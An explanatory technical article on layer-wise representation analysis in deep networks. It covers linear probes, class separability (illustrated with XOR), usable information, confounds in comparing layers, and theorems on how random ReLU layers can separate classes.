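# Layer-wise representation analysis: linear probes, separability and class geometry in deep networks

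## What a layer's representation is and why its class structure is measured

Layer-wise representation analysis is a family of methods for finding out what a deep neural network computes between its input and output. The network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers, then turns that list into another, and so on until the last list gives the answer. Researchers record the intermediate lists for many inputs and measure them, for example by checking how well a very simple classifier can sort them into categories. They developed these methods largely on image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "dog", and now apply them to language models too.

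### Units, layers and hyperplanes

A neural network is built from units. Each unit takes a vector of inputs $x$, computes the weighted sum $z = w \cdot x + b$ from a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes $z$ through a nonlinear function to get its activation (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.9), bias 0.5 and input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1), $z$ is 0.87 and so is the activation. If the bias is −0.5 instead, $z$ is −0.13 and the activation is 0.

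A layer is a set of units that all take the same vector as input, and its activations together form the input to the next layer. The *representation* of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations that the network produces there. A layer of 2,048 units gives every input a vector of 2,048 numbers, which is the same thing as a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. The geometric reading is the useful one here: run a thousand cat pictures through the network and there is a cloud of a thousand cat points at each layer. (Many architectures produce one vector per image location or per word. The analyst then also needs a *readout*, a rule such as averaging over positions or taking the last word's vector, to get a single point per input.)

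A hyperplane is a flat boundary in such a space, the set of points $h$ where $w \cdot h + b = 0$. It is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Two classes are *linearly separable* if some hyperplane has all points of one class on one side and all points of the other class on the opposite side.

Flat boundaries matter because the last step of a standard classifier is linear. The network gives class $i$ the score $w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ is the final hidden representation, and the class with the highest score wins. Class $i$ therefore beats class $j$ exactly where

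$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot h + (b_i - b_j) > 0,$$

which is one side of a hyperplane. A network can label all its training examples correctly only if hyperplanes of this sort separate the classes in its final representation. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class, so lowering it pushes the final representation toward separability.

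The loss contains no term for class separability in the earlier layers. Training adjusts those layers only through their effect on the output. Two networks that produce the same outputs have the same loss, even if one separates the classes gradually from layer to layer and the other keeps them mixed until the last hidden layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, accordingly call any separability in the intermediate layers a "by-product". Researchers have to measure whether it appears there, and how early.

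### XOR: two classes that no line divides

Exclusive or (XOR) is the standard small example of a layer making classes separable. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) form the class "same", and (0,1) and (1,0) form the class "different".

No line separates the two classes. Jurafsky and Martin credit Minsky and Papert (1969) with proving that a single unit cannot compute XOR. To see this for a linear boundary, suppose $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ were positive on both "different" points and negative on both "same" points. Its values at (0,1) and (1,0) sum to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, which must then be positive. Its values at (0,0) and (1,1) sum to the same expression, which must then be negative, a contradiction. Geometrically, the four points are the corners of a square and each class is a pair of opposite corners, so the segments joining the pairs are the diagonals, which cross in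 the middle. More generally, a hyperplane can separate two finite sets of points exactly when their convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes around them) do not meet.

Now add a hidden layer with two units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Class | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score $h_1 - 2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
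| (0,1) | different | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | different | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | same | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The score $h_1 - 2h_2$ is 1 for both "different" inputs and 0 for both "same" inputs, so a threshold at 1/2 classifies all four correctly. In the hidden layer's plane, that threshold is the straight line $h_1 - 2h_2 = 1/2$.

The ReLU makes it possible to separate the two classes with a straight cut. Without it, the two hidden sums would place the inputs at (0,−1), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1). These points lie on one straight line, with the "different" class midway between the two "same" points, so no straight cut can separate it from both. The ReLU changes only one number, raising the second coordinate of (0,−1) to 0. The points then no longer lie on one line, and a straight cut can pass between (1,0) and the other two. Somebody picked the weights in this example by hand. In a real network training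 finds them, and nobody knows in advance which layer will make the classes separable.

### Easier to read, with nothing added

The class is easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input, even though the hidden layer cannot contain more information about the class. The layer computes its values from the input alone, and it even merges two inputs, (0,1) and (1,0), into one point.

The formal version of "cannot know more" is the data processing inequality. Write $I(X;Y)$ for the mutual information between an input $X$ and its label $Y$, the number of bits by which seeing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. For any representation $h(X)$ that a network computes from $X$,

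$$I(h(X); Y) \le I(X; Y).$$

If the four XOR input pairs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits. The hidden layer maps the pairs to three distinct points with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which carry 1.5 bits. The lost half bit identifies which of the two values was 1 when they differ. Both the input and the hidden layer carry 1 bit about the label, so in terms of information, the layer's only effect is a small loss.

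Alain and Bengio started from the same puzzle, which they illustrate with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The printout holds more information, but someone who must decide quickly whether to run can use only the photograph. Mutual information doesn't capture this difference because it measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition by limiting the reader. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, each of which turns an input into a probability for every label. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

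$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

The usable information is how much that loss drops when the predictor is given $X$. It equals the lowest average loss within the family when the predictor is given no input, and so must output the same probabilities every time, minus $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

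For XOR, let $\mathcal{V}$ be the linear classifiers that output probabilities (logistic regression). At the input, the best of them ignores $x$ altogether and answers 50–50. Both classes have their mean at (1/2, 1/2), so at zero weights the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, and since the loss is convex that point is the minimum. The loss is 1 bit with the input and 1 bit without it, and the usable information is 0. In the hidden layer, scaling up the separating score drives the loss as close to zero as one likes, so the usable information is the full 1 bit. (A line at the input can still get three of the four points right. So even here 75% accuracy goes with zero usable bits, and the choice of score matters.)

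Xu and colleagues describe their quantity as violating the data processing inequality, with decryption as the plainest case: a decrypted message contains nothing that the ciphertext did not, but a reader of ordinary language can use only the decrypted message. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on unit tests for datasets, denies that this is a violation, because a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement seems to be about wording. The inequality still holds for Shannon's mutual information, but it does not cover usable information, which is a different quantity. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, resolve a broader family of such paradoxes in the same way, by limiting the observer's computation. One of their cases is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned almost nothing by the classical measure,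 even though it reached superhuman strength from the rules of its games and a short learning algorithm, with no human data.

Layer-wise measurements of class structure show how accessible the label is to a given type of classifier. For example, a classifier with one hidden layer can decode the XOR label perfectly from the input, but a linear classifier cannot. A claim that "the class is readable at layer 5" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the classifier. Linear classifiers are the usual choice, which is reasonable because the network's own last step is one.

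### Origins in neuroscience and kernel methods

Vision neuroscientists drew this distinction years before probing became common. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, treat the eye's response to one glimpse as a point in a space with about a million dimensions, one per output cell of the retina. As a face turns or moves closer, its point travels along a curved surface, which they call the object's manifold. The manifolds of two faces do not intersect, but they are crumpled together like two sheets of paper, so no hyperplane separates them. On this view, recognition is usually hard because the information is badly formatted and only rarely because it is missing, and the visual system's job is to untangle the manifolds stage by stage.

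Their evidence came from linear classifiers. They and their collaborators had found that such a classifier could tell an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, even when the object's position and size changed. More powerful nonlinear classifiers did not do much better. Linear classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population of neurons from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. This contrast is good evidence that the format changes between the two areas, though only the inferotemporal data came from real neurons.

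DiCarlo and Cox also noticed that a system can untangle manifolds in more than one way. It can collapse each manifold to a point, which discards pose and position, or it can flatten the manifolds and keep them apart, so that a linear readout can still recover the pose. They thought the brain flattens them. The XOR layer collapses the "different" class and leaves the two "same" points well apart.

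Researchers have since applied this vocabulary to artificial networks. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) define a class's manifold as the representations of all inputs in that class, and describe learning useful features as untangling these manifolds. Their formal definition uses the convex hull of each class's representations, which makes no difference to a linear classifier, for the reason the crossing diagonals illustrate.

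The first systematic layer-by-layer measurement of trained networks in this line was probably that of Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*. At each layer they computed the similarity of every pair of examples with a Gaussian kernel,

$$k_l(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_l(x) - h_l(x')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the representation at layer $l$ and $\sigma$ sets the distance at which similarity fades. They then extracted the leading $d$ principal components of the resulting matrix, fitted a linear classifier to those components alone, and recorded its error $e(d)$. In a good representation the error is low at small $d$. On the four XOR inputs, the class labels coincide with the last and weakest of the four components whatever the value of $\sigma$, so a perfect fit needs $d = 4$. The hidden layer has only three distinct points, and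 three components always suffice.

Montavon and colleagues applied this to networks with two hidden layers, trained on 10,000 handwritten digits (from MNIST) or 10,000 small grayscale photographs (from CIFAR). From layer to layer, the classifier reached lower error with fewer components, but where this improvement occurred depended on the architecture. On the digits, much of it came in the first layers of a plain fully connected network, but in the last layer of a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. On the photographs, it came only in the last layer of the fully connected network and was spread across the layers of the convolutional one. Raising the learning rate or training for longer also shifted the improvement toward the early layers. The networks were shallow, and the measurements used the same images as training, so the errors may be lower than they would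 be on new images. Still, the results show that the task alone does not determine where classes separate.

Alain and Bengio's linear probes followed in 2016 and dropped the kernel, fitting a linear classifier directly to each layer. Today's measurements fall into three kinds:

- Probes: small classifiers that researchers train on a frozen layer's representations and score on held-out examples.
- Class geometry: statistics of how the labeled clouds lie in space, such as the spread within classes relative to the spread between their means.
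- Label-free statistics: properties of the whole cloud, such as the number of dimensions it occupies, that ignore the classes altogether.

Majhi (2026) surveys similar material in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* and points out that a probe tests for a decision boundary and does not measure the geometry of the classes' point clouds. In the XOR hidden layer, for example, a linear classifier gets every point right, but the nearest neighbor of (0,0) is (1,0), a member of the other class at distance 1. The other point in (0,0)'s class, (2,1), is more than twice as far away.

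## Training a linear probe at every layer

Training one linear probe per layer and scoring each on new examples gives a curve of accuracy against depth. The labels can be the network's own classes or any other annotated property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the practice in language processing to studies from 2015 that tested word vectors for grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for vision networks at about the same time.

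### The procedure

The running example here is a study of speech by Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*. They probed Gemma-4-12B, a language model that accepts raw audio. The model turns each 40-millisecond slice of sound into a vector of 3,840 numbers and passes it through 48 layers. Counting the initial vector, each slice has 49 representations to probe.

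1. **Freeze the network.** Nothing in the later steps may change its weights.
2. **Choose a readout.** Rahul and colleagues kept one vector per slice to predict which speech sound (phone) it contains, and averaged over the whole recording to predict who is speaking. The choice can change which layer comes out best.
3. **Store the activations.** Run every example through the network once and save the result. Fitting a probe takes many passes over the data, so this saves a lot of time: Alain and Bengio could push about 100 images per second through their network, but read about 6,000 stored representations per second from disk.
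4. **Fit a classifier at each layer.** For a representation $h$, the probe outputs the probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, where $W$ holds one row of weights per class and softmax turns scores $s_i$ into probabilities $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Choose $W$ and $b$ to minimize the average cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights:

$$L(W, b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\, \mathrm{softmax}(Wh_i + b)_{y_i} + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2.$$

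5. **Choose the regularization strength $\lambda$ on validation data**, separately for each layer. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) describes a thorough version, which tries 26 strengths per class and picks among them by three-fold cross-validation.
6. **Report accuracy on held-out examples** that played no part in fitting or tuning.
7. **Plot accuracy against depth**, with the same examples and the same splits at every layer, so that differences along the curve come from the representations.

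Step 6 matters more than it may seem to. A hyperplane in $d$ dimensions can split $d + 1$ points in general position in any way. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained probes to tell true from false answers inside three chat models, with 280 training examples per dataset and representations of at least 3,584 dimensions. A linear probe of that size can generally fit the training labels perfectly even if they are assigned at random, so training accuracy would carry no information.

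If the same speakers appear in both the training and held-out sets, a phone probe can score higher by using features specific to their voices. Rahul and colleagues therefore put different speakers in the two sets wherever the task allowed it. They also rescaled every feature to zero mean and unit variance, using means and variances computed on the training set only. To check the probe itself, they trained a copy on shuffled labels at every layer, a method similar to the control tasks covered in the next section.

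### One minimum, and no gradient into the network

The loss on one example is $-s_y + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$, where $s = Wh + b$ and $y$ is the correct class. The scores are linear in $W$ and $b$, and the log-sum-exp function is convex, so the loss is convex in the probe's parameters. Averaging over examples and adding the penalty keeps it convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so fitting the same probe to the same data should give the same predictions from any starting point. A probe with its own hidden layer lacks that guarantee, which is why Alain and Bengio advised against it at the time.

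A penalty with $\lambda > 0$ also ensures that the loss has a minimum. Without the penalty, if a hyperplane separates the training classes perfectly, multiplying $W$ and $b$ by ever larger constants keeps pushing the loss toward zero, so the solution depends on when the optimizer stops.

Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, but it can still take a long time. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* reports that linear classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, can converge so slowly that a longer run or a different learning-rate schedule changes the results significantly. On the smaller datasets, the paper used linear support vector machines and a different solver, which gave more robust results. A difference of a point or two between layers may therefore be due to probes that haven't finished training.

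Training a probe can also distort the result by changing the network. Gradient descent passes the derivative of a loss backward through everything that produced it. If the derivative of a probe's loss reached the network, training would adjust the earlier layers to make the labels easier to separate at the probed layer, and the experimenter would be measuring an effect of the probe. Training on stored activations prevents this because the probe has no connection to the network. Training probes alongside the network requires a stop-gradient operation, which passes values forward unchanged and sends a zero derivative back.

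### Alain and Bengio's experiments

Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on a pretrained ResNet-50, an image classifier whose 16 main blocks each add a correction to their input, to predict the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. Validation error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.76 after block 7, 0.51 after block 13 and 0.31 after block 16 (add_7, add_13 and add_16 in their notation). The only rise was from 0.76 to 0.77, between blocks 7 and 8. They found this nearly steady decline surprising and did not settle on an explanation.

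They repeated the experiment on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, after two weeks of training. Some of its layers have hundreds of thousands of activations per image, and a probe on all of them can take more storage than the network itself, so they kept 1,000 randomly chosen features at each of 17 probe locations. Probe error again fell almost monotonically with depth. Inception v3 also has an auxiliary classifier partway up that, unlike the probes, sends gradients into the network. Its error was slightly lower than the main output's when they checked.

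Their last experiment used probes to find a fault in a network. They built a deliberately unreasonable network for classifying handwritten digits, with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units, too deep to train in the ordinary way. Then they added a skip connection that carried the input past the first half. The network now trained, and the loss alone would not have revealed a problem. But the probes showed that the skip connection had left the first 64 layers carrying no useful signal, even though their weights were not zero. This is probably the most convincing use of probes in the paper, because the conclusion depends on whether probes in the first half can classify digits at all, not on small differences between layers.

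### The number of features grows with depth

The ResNet-50 curve requires a fine comparison between layers, and that comparison was uneven because the probes on later blocks received more features. Each block outputs a grid of image locations with a vector at each one. Alain and Bengio pooled over the locations, which left one feature per channel, and ResNet-50 has more channels in its later blocks.

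| ResNet-50 blocks | Features per probe | Error after first block of group | Error after last block of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

A probe for 1,000 classes has about 257,000 adjustable parameters at the first block and about 2 million at the last. More features give a linear classifier more ways to separate the same images, so some of the improvement across layers could come from the larger probes. If the input was pooled like the other layers, its probe had only three features, the average red, green and blue values of the photograph, and its 0.99 error reflects what a linear classifier can do with those.

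The increase in feature count can explain only part of the fall in error. Error fell by 0.63 from block 1 to block 16, and 0.53 of that came from steps between blocks with equal feature counts. The count doubles three times. Error changed by only 0.01 at the first two doublings, once down and once up, and fell from 0.51 to 0.41 at the last. So the trend is real, but the size of the gap between early and late layers is unreliable, because a 256-feature probe may be too small to show what the early blocks contain.

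Each Inception v3 probe used 1,000 features, which were a quarter of the 4,000 available at one location and about 0.2% of the 426,320 at another. Alain and Bengio wrote that they saw no simple, fair solution, but that most locations were roughly comparable because 13 of the 17 had more than 100,000 features.

Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Split-Brain Autoencoders*, made the number of features roughly equal across layers by shrinking each layer's grid and keeping every channel. In the image classifier AlexNet, the first layer's 55 × 55 grid of 96 channels became 10 × 10 × 96, or 9,600 features, and the fifth layer's 13 × 13 grid of 256 channels became 6 × 6 × 256, or 9,216. Accuracy on ImageNet still rose with each layer, from 19.3% at the first to 36.3%, 44.2%, 48.3% and 50.5%. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* applies the same method to ResNet-50,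 with about 9,000 features at each of five depths, and reports accuracies of 11.6%, 33.3%, 48.7%, 67.9% and 75.5%. These two results are better evidence than the original curve that class separability grows with depth in trained classifiers.

Linear probing does not guarantee that accuracy rises with depth. The same 2019 paper probes a ResNet-50 trained without class labels to work out how the tiles of a shuffled image fit together. Probe accuracy climbs to 45.7% at the fourth depth and then drops to 34.2% at the fifth, with the number of features held roughly constant.

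Reducing layers to the same number of features doesn't make the comparison fully equal. Zhang and colleagues shrank the first AlexNet layer about 30-fold and the fifth less than 5-fold, so the first lost more detail. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a control that treats the layers of a language model more evenly, by multiplying each layer's representation by a random matrix that reduces it to 64 numbers and probing those.

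Most language models have the same width at every layer, so the feature count is not a problem, but the scale of the activations can be. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found that the typical size (root mean square) of an activation in OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. To produce the same scores from activations $c$ times smaller, a probe needs weights $c$ times larger, which raises the penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ by a factor of $c^2$ if $\lambda$ is the same at every layer. With these numbers, the penalty for identical predictions would be roughly 60 times larger in the early layers. Either standardizing the features or tuning $\lambda$ at each layer removes most of this disadvantage. A fair comparison therefore holds fixed the feature count, the scale,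 the examples and the tuning effort.

### Reading the curve

A rise in probe accuracy from one layer to the next means that the property has become easier for a linear classifier to use. In an ordinary image classifier, the data processing inequality implies that a layer can't contain more information about the label than the layer before it. In a language model, the inequality applies to all positions taken together, but a single position's vector can gain information between layers because it can receive it from other positions.

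The phone results of Rahul and colleagues probably combine both effects. They scored their 57-way probe by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then averages over classes, so rare phones count as much as common ones. The score rose from 0.04 for the initial vectors, each computed from only 40 milliseconds of audio, to 0.646 at layer 11, then fell to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 0.016. For voice pitch, by contrast, a linear probe could predict 93% of the variance by layer 4 and still 24% at the final layer.

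A drop in probe accuracy like the one for phone identity is ambiguous. The later layers may have discarded the property, they may keep it in a form that isn't linearly separable, or the network may have moved it to positions that the probe doesn't read. The accuracy curve alone doesn't show that a property is absent, although Belinkov points out that researchers have often interpreted low probe accuracy that way.

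Many probe curves are nearly flat around their best layer, so the exact location of the peak means little. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probes for the ethical framework behind a model's reasoning, scored by the divergence between predicted and actual distributions (lower is better). In Llama-3.3-70B, the best of 81 layers was layer 63, at 0.1234, but layer 50 scored 0.1241 and 26 layers came within 0.005 of the best. Reporting only that moral framework information peaks at layer 63 would be accurate but misleading. The best of many noisy scores also tends to be too optimistic, because choosing it favors layers where noise happened to improve the score. Rahul and colleagues report two more stable measures alongside the peak: the earliest layer within one standard error of it, and the unbroken range of layers that reach at least 95% of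 it.

The layer where a property first becomes readable can differ from the layer where accuracy peaks, and it depends on the threshold chosen. For two balanced classes, Reblitz-Richardson defines the onset layer as the first with accuracy of at least 0.6. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) instead uses changes between layers, marking a "jumping point" where accuracy noticeably improves and a "converging point" where it levels off or starts to decline. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, tested on ImageNet, where chance accuracy is 0.1%, a 10% threshold puts the onset at block 2 and a 50% threshold puts it at block 14, while accuracy peaks at block 16. Two papers can therefore report different layers for where a network "recognizes objects" even when their measurements are identical.

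### When accuracy reaches its ceiling

On an easy task, many layers score near 100%, so accuracy can't rank them. Aiersilan had the same problem with AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random true statement above a random false one, on simple statements about topics such as capitals and chemical symbols. AUROC reached 1.000 across several late blocks, "making the argmax arbitrary". For the Llama model, the best block was 32 with a linear probe and 28 with a small nonlinear one, whereas on three harder datasets the peaks lay between blocks 13 and 17. Whether a probe reaches the maximum score also depends on the metric. The linear probe that scored 1.00 on AUROC labeled only 93.3% of the statements correctly, so it ranked them almost perfectly but put its cutoff in the wrong place.

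*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a probe on all 4,096 activations of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, scored 1.000 at all 32 layers. When the probe was restricted to a single direction in that space, its scores differed between layers and were highest at layer 5. Using a weaker probe is therefore one way to reveal differences between layers when a stronger probe scores perfectly at all of them.

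Reblitz-Richardson proposes keeping the probe and adding noise. After training a probe at layer $\ell$ on clean activations, add random Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to every activation of the test examples, and raise $\sigma$ step by step until accuracy drops below 0.6. The *critical noise* is the first step where that happens:

$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma \in S : A(f_\ell, h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

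where $A$ is the accuracy of the probe $f_\ell$ and $S$ is a short list of noise levels. A low value means that the representation is fragile.

For a linear probe, the critical noise measures how far points lie from the hyperplane. Noise moves a point toward or away from the hyperplane by a random distance with standard deviation $\sigma$. A correctly labeled point at distance $m$ stays on its side with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all points lie at the same distance, accuracy falls to 0.6 when $m/\sigma \approx 0.25$, so the critical noise is about $4m$. Raising $m$ from 0.1 to 10 leaves clean accuracy at 100% but increases the critical noise a hundredfold. However, the tested noise levels are coarse. With the original steps of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, a distance of 0.7 gives a critical noise of 3 and a distance of 0.8 gives 10.

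The main experiment followed OLMo-2 1B through early training, using 37 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from step 0 to step 36,000. The probes had to distinguish the two sentences in each of 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", where one word separates moral from neutral content. Mean accuracy over the 16 layers rose only from 0.94 at step 4,000 to 0.95 at step 36,000, while mean critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, with the list of noise levels extended to 100. At step 36,000, critical noise averaged 10.0 in late layers and 1.4 in early ones.

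Most of that pattern came from activation scale. If a layer's activations are eight times larger, so are the distances to the hyperplane, and the probe tolerates eight times as much noise even though its tolerance relative to activation size is unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson reran the test after rescaling each layer to unit size. The late layers' advantage, which had been 7-fold at step 36,000 and nearly 15-fold at its height, shrank to about 2-fold. Mean critical noise also no longer declined over training, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000. On this evidence, the noise test adds little to what the flat accuracy curve already showed.

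The result that survived compares three fine-tuned copies of the model, one trained on fables and fairy tales, one on Darwin, and one on repeated statements like "Stealing is wrong". Their peak probe accuracies were 0.740, 0.750 and 0.750. The copy trained on repeated statements was the most fragile, with a scale-corrected critical noise of 1.37, against 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The 95% interval for its difference from the fable copy barely excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91). The accuracies were nearly equal but well below the ceiling, so this is a weak test of how well the measure works once accuracy has saturated. The measure takes little compute and the reasoning behind it is sound, but anyone comparing layers with it should rescale the activations first.

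Using a harder task may be the simpler remedy. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 200 pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to parents to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him. Accuracy on these pairs leveled off near 0.77, well below the maximum of 1. In a companion test on the same pairs, the best layer settled between layers 8 and 10 for the rest of the run, while accuracy on the one-word swaps was uniformly high across layers.

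## Separating what the layer holds from what the probe learns

A linear probe for 45 classes on a 4,096-dimensional layer has more than 184,000 weights of its own. If it scores well, the layer may represent the classes in a way that makes them linearly separable, or the probe may have learned a rule that would work on almost any representation of the same inputs. Researchers have several controls for distinguishing these cases, but they disagree about what some of the controls measure.

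### How many labelings a hyperplane can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways of splitting points into two classes with a hyperplane. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position (no $d$ of them are linearly dependent). The number of two-class labelings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

A probe with a bias can move its hyperplane off the origin, which has the same effect as one extra dimension.

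The formula comes from adding one point at a time. Every separable labeling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through that point uses up one dimension, so

$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

The four XOR corners are a simple case for checking the formula. Two dimensions plus a bias give $d = 3$, so $C(4,3) = 2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labelings are linearly separable. The other two are XOR and its reverse.

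Dividing by $2^N$ gives the chance that a random labeling is separable, which equals the chance that $N-1$ fair coin flips produce at most $d-1$ heads. For 5,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, 4,999 flips average about 2,500 heads with a standard deviation of 35. The chance that the labeling is inseparable equals the chance of more than 4,095 heads, which is about 45 standard deviations above the average and has a probability below $10^{-400}$. A linear probe can therefore almost surely reach 100% training accuracy on random labels. In the same 4,096 dimensions, the chance of separability is exactly one half at 8,192 points, or two per dimension (the benchmark behind manifold capacity, which a later section covers), and less than one in a trillion at 9,000 points.

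In this count, $d$ is the number of dimensions the points span. If the activations lie in a 500-dimensional subspace, a random labeling of 5,000 points is almost certainly not linearly separable. If they lie near such a subspace but not in it, the count for 4,096 dimensions still applies, but the separating hyperplane may need very large weights, and the probe's penalty keeps weights small.

Held-out accuracy shows when a probe has merely memorized coin-flip labels, because it drops to 50% on new flips. It doesn't help when the probe finds a rule that works on new examples but doesn't depend on the network's training.

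### What an untrained network already gives

The natural check is to run the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. Alain and Bengio did this with a small digit classifier with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Before any training, probe error on test digits fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, and the first ReLU made the biggest difference. A probe accuracy of 98% in the trained network would therefore be weak evidence that training had helped, even though guessing gets only about 10%.

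The gap can be just as small in language models. ELMo computes a vector for each word of a sentence using two recurrent layers that read in both directions. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to predict each word's part of speech from these vectors. The probes reached 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, compared with 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network. Training the network mattered more for a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. Probes on the two trained layers scored 89.7% and 84.5% on this task, compared with 79.9% on the untrained network.

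"Untrained" baselines differ in which weights they randomize. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers that add context. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, randomized every parameter of the language model GPT-2. Their linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 38.8%, where always guessing the most common tag gives 12.6%. The models and datasets also differ, but the choice of weights to randomize probably explains much of the contrast, so a random baseline is hard to interpret without knowing which weights were left intact.

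### Why random layers can separate classes

A random ReLU layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$ with weights drawn from a normal distribution. In the theorems below, the biases are drawn uniformly from an interval unless noted. Each unit is zero on one side of a randomly placed hyperplane and increases linearly with distance from it on the other. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the units' outputs, and with enough units it can approximate a curved boundary in the input space.

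In *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) proved that two random layers can, with high probability, make any two bounded classes linearly separable if the classes are a positive distance apart. For finite sets of points at a fixed minimum distance, the first layer needs a width that grows with the logarithm of the number of points, and the second needs one that grows as a power of that number. The labels can be arbitrary, so the theorem covers memorizing randomly labeled points. For classes that fill a region of $d$-dimensional space, the width that suffices for the second layer can grow exponentially with $d$.

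Data with few intrinsic dimensions needs far less. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, modeled two classes as $r$-dimensional flat subspaces that meet only at the origin. They proved that one random layer without biases separates them with probability at least $1-\delta$ if its width is of order

$$\frac{r^3}{\sin^2\theta_{\min}}\,\log\frac{r}{\delta},$$

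where $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, whose classes they describe as having a rank on the order of ten, this suggests a width on the order of a thousand. The proof uses units that square their input. With ReLU units, they found similar width requirements in experiments but did not prove them.

In November 2026, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, brought the dependence on dimension down to linear for ReLU networks. Each class in their theorem is a finite union of closed convex cells, which may extend to infinity. Cells of opposite classes must keep a positive distance. Take all the difference vectors between two such cells, and all positive multiples of those vectors. The resulting cone, with its limit points added, must not contain a complete straight line. Bounded cells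 that don't touch always meet this condition. The classes are then separable with probability at least $1-\eta$ if the first layer's biases have a wide enough range and the widths $n$ and $\hat n$ satisfy

$$\hat n \gtrsim \theta_2\,(\omega^2 + 1), \qquad n \gtrsim \theta_1\left(\omega^2 + 1 + \log\frac{N_+N_-}{\eta}\right).$$

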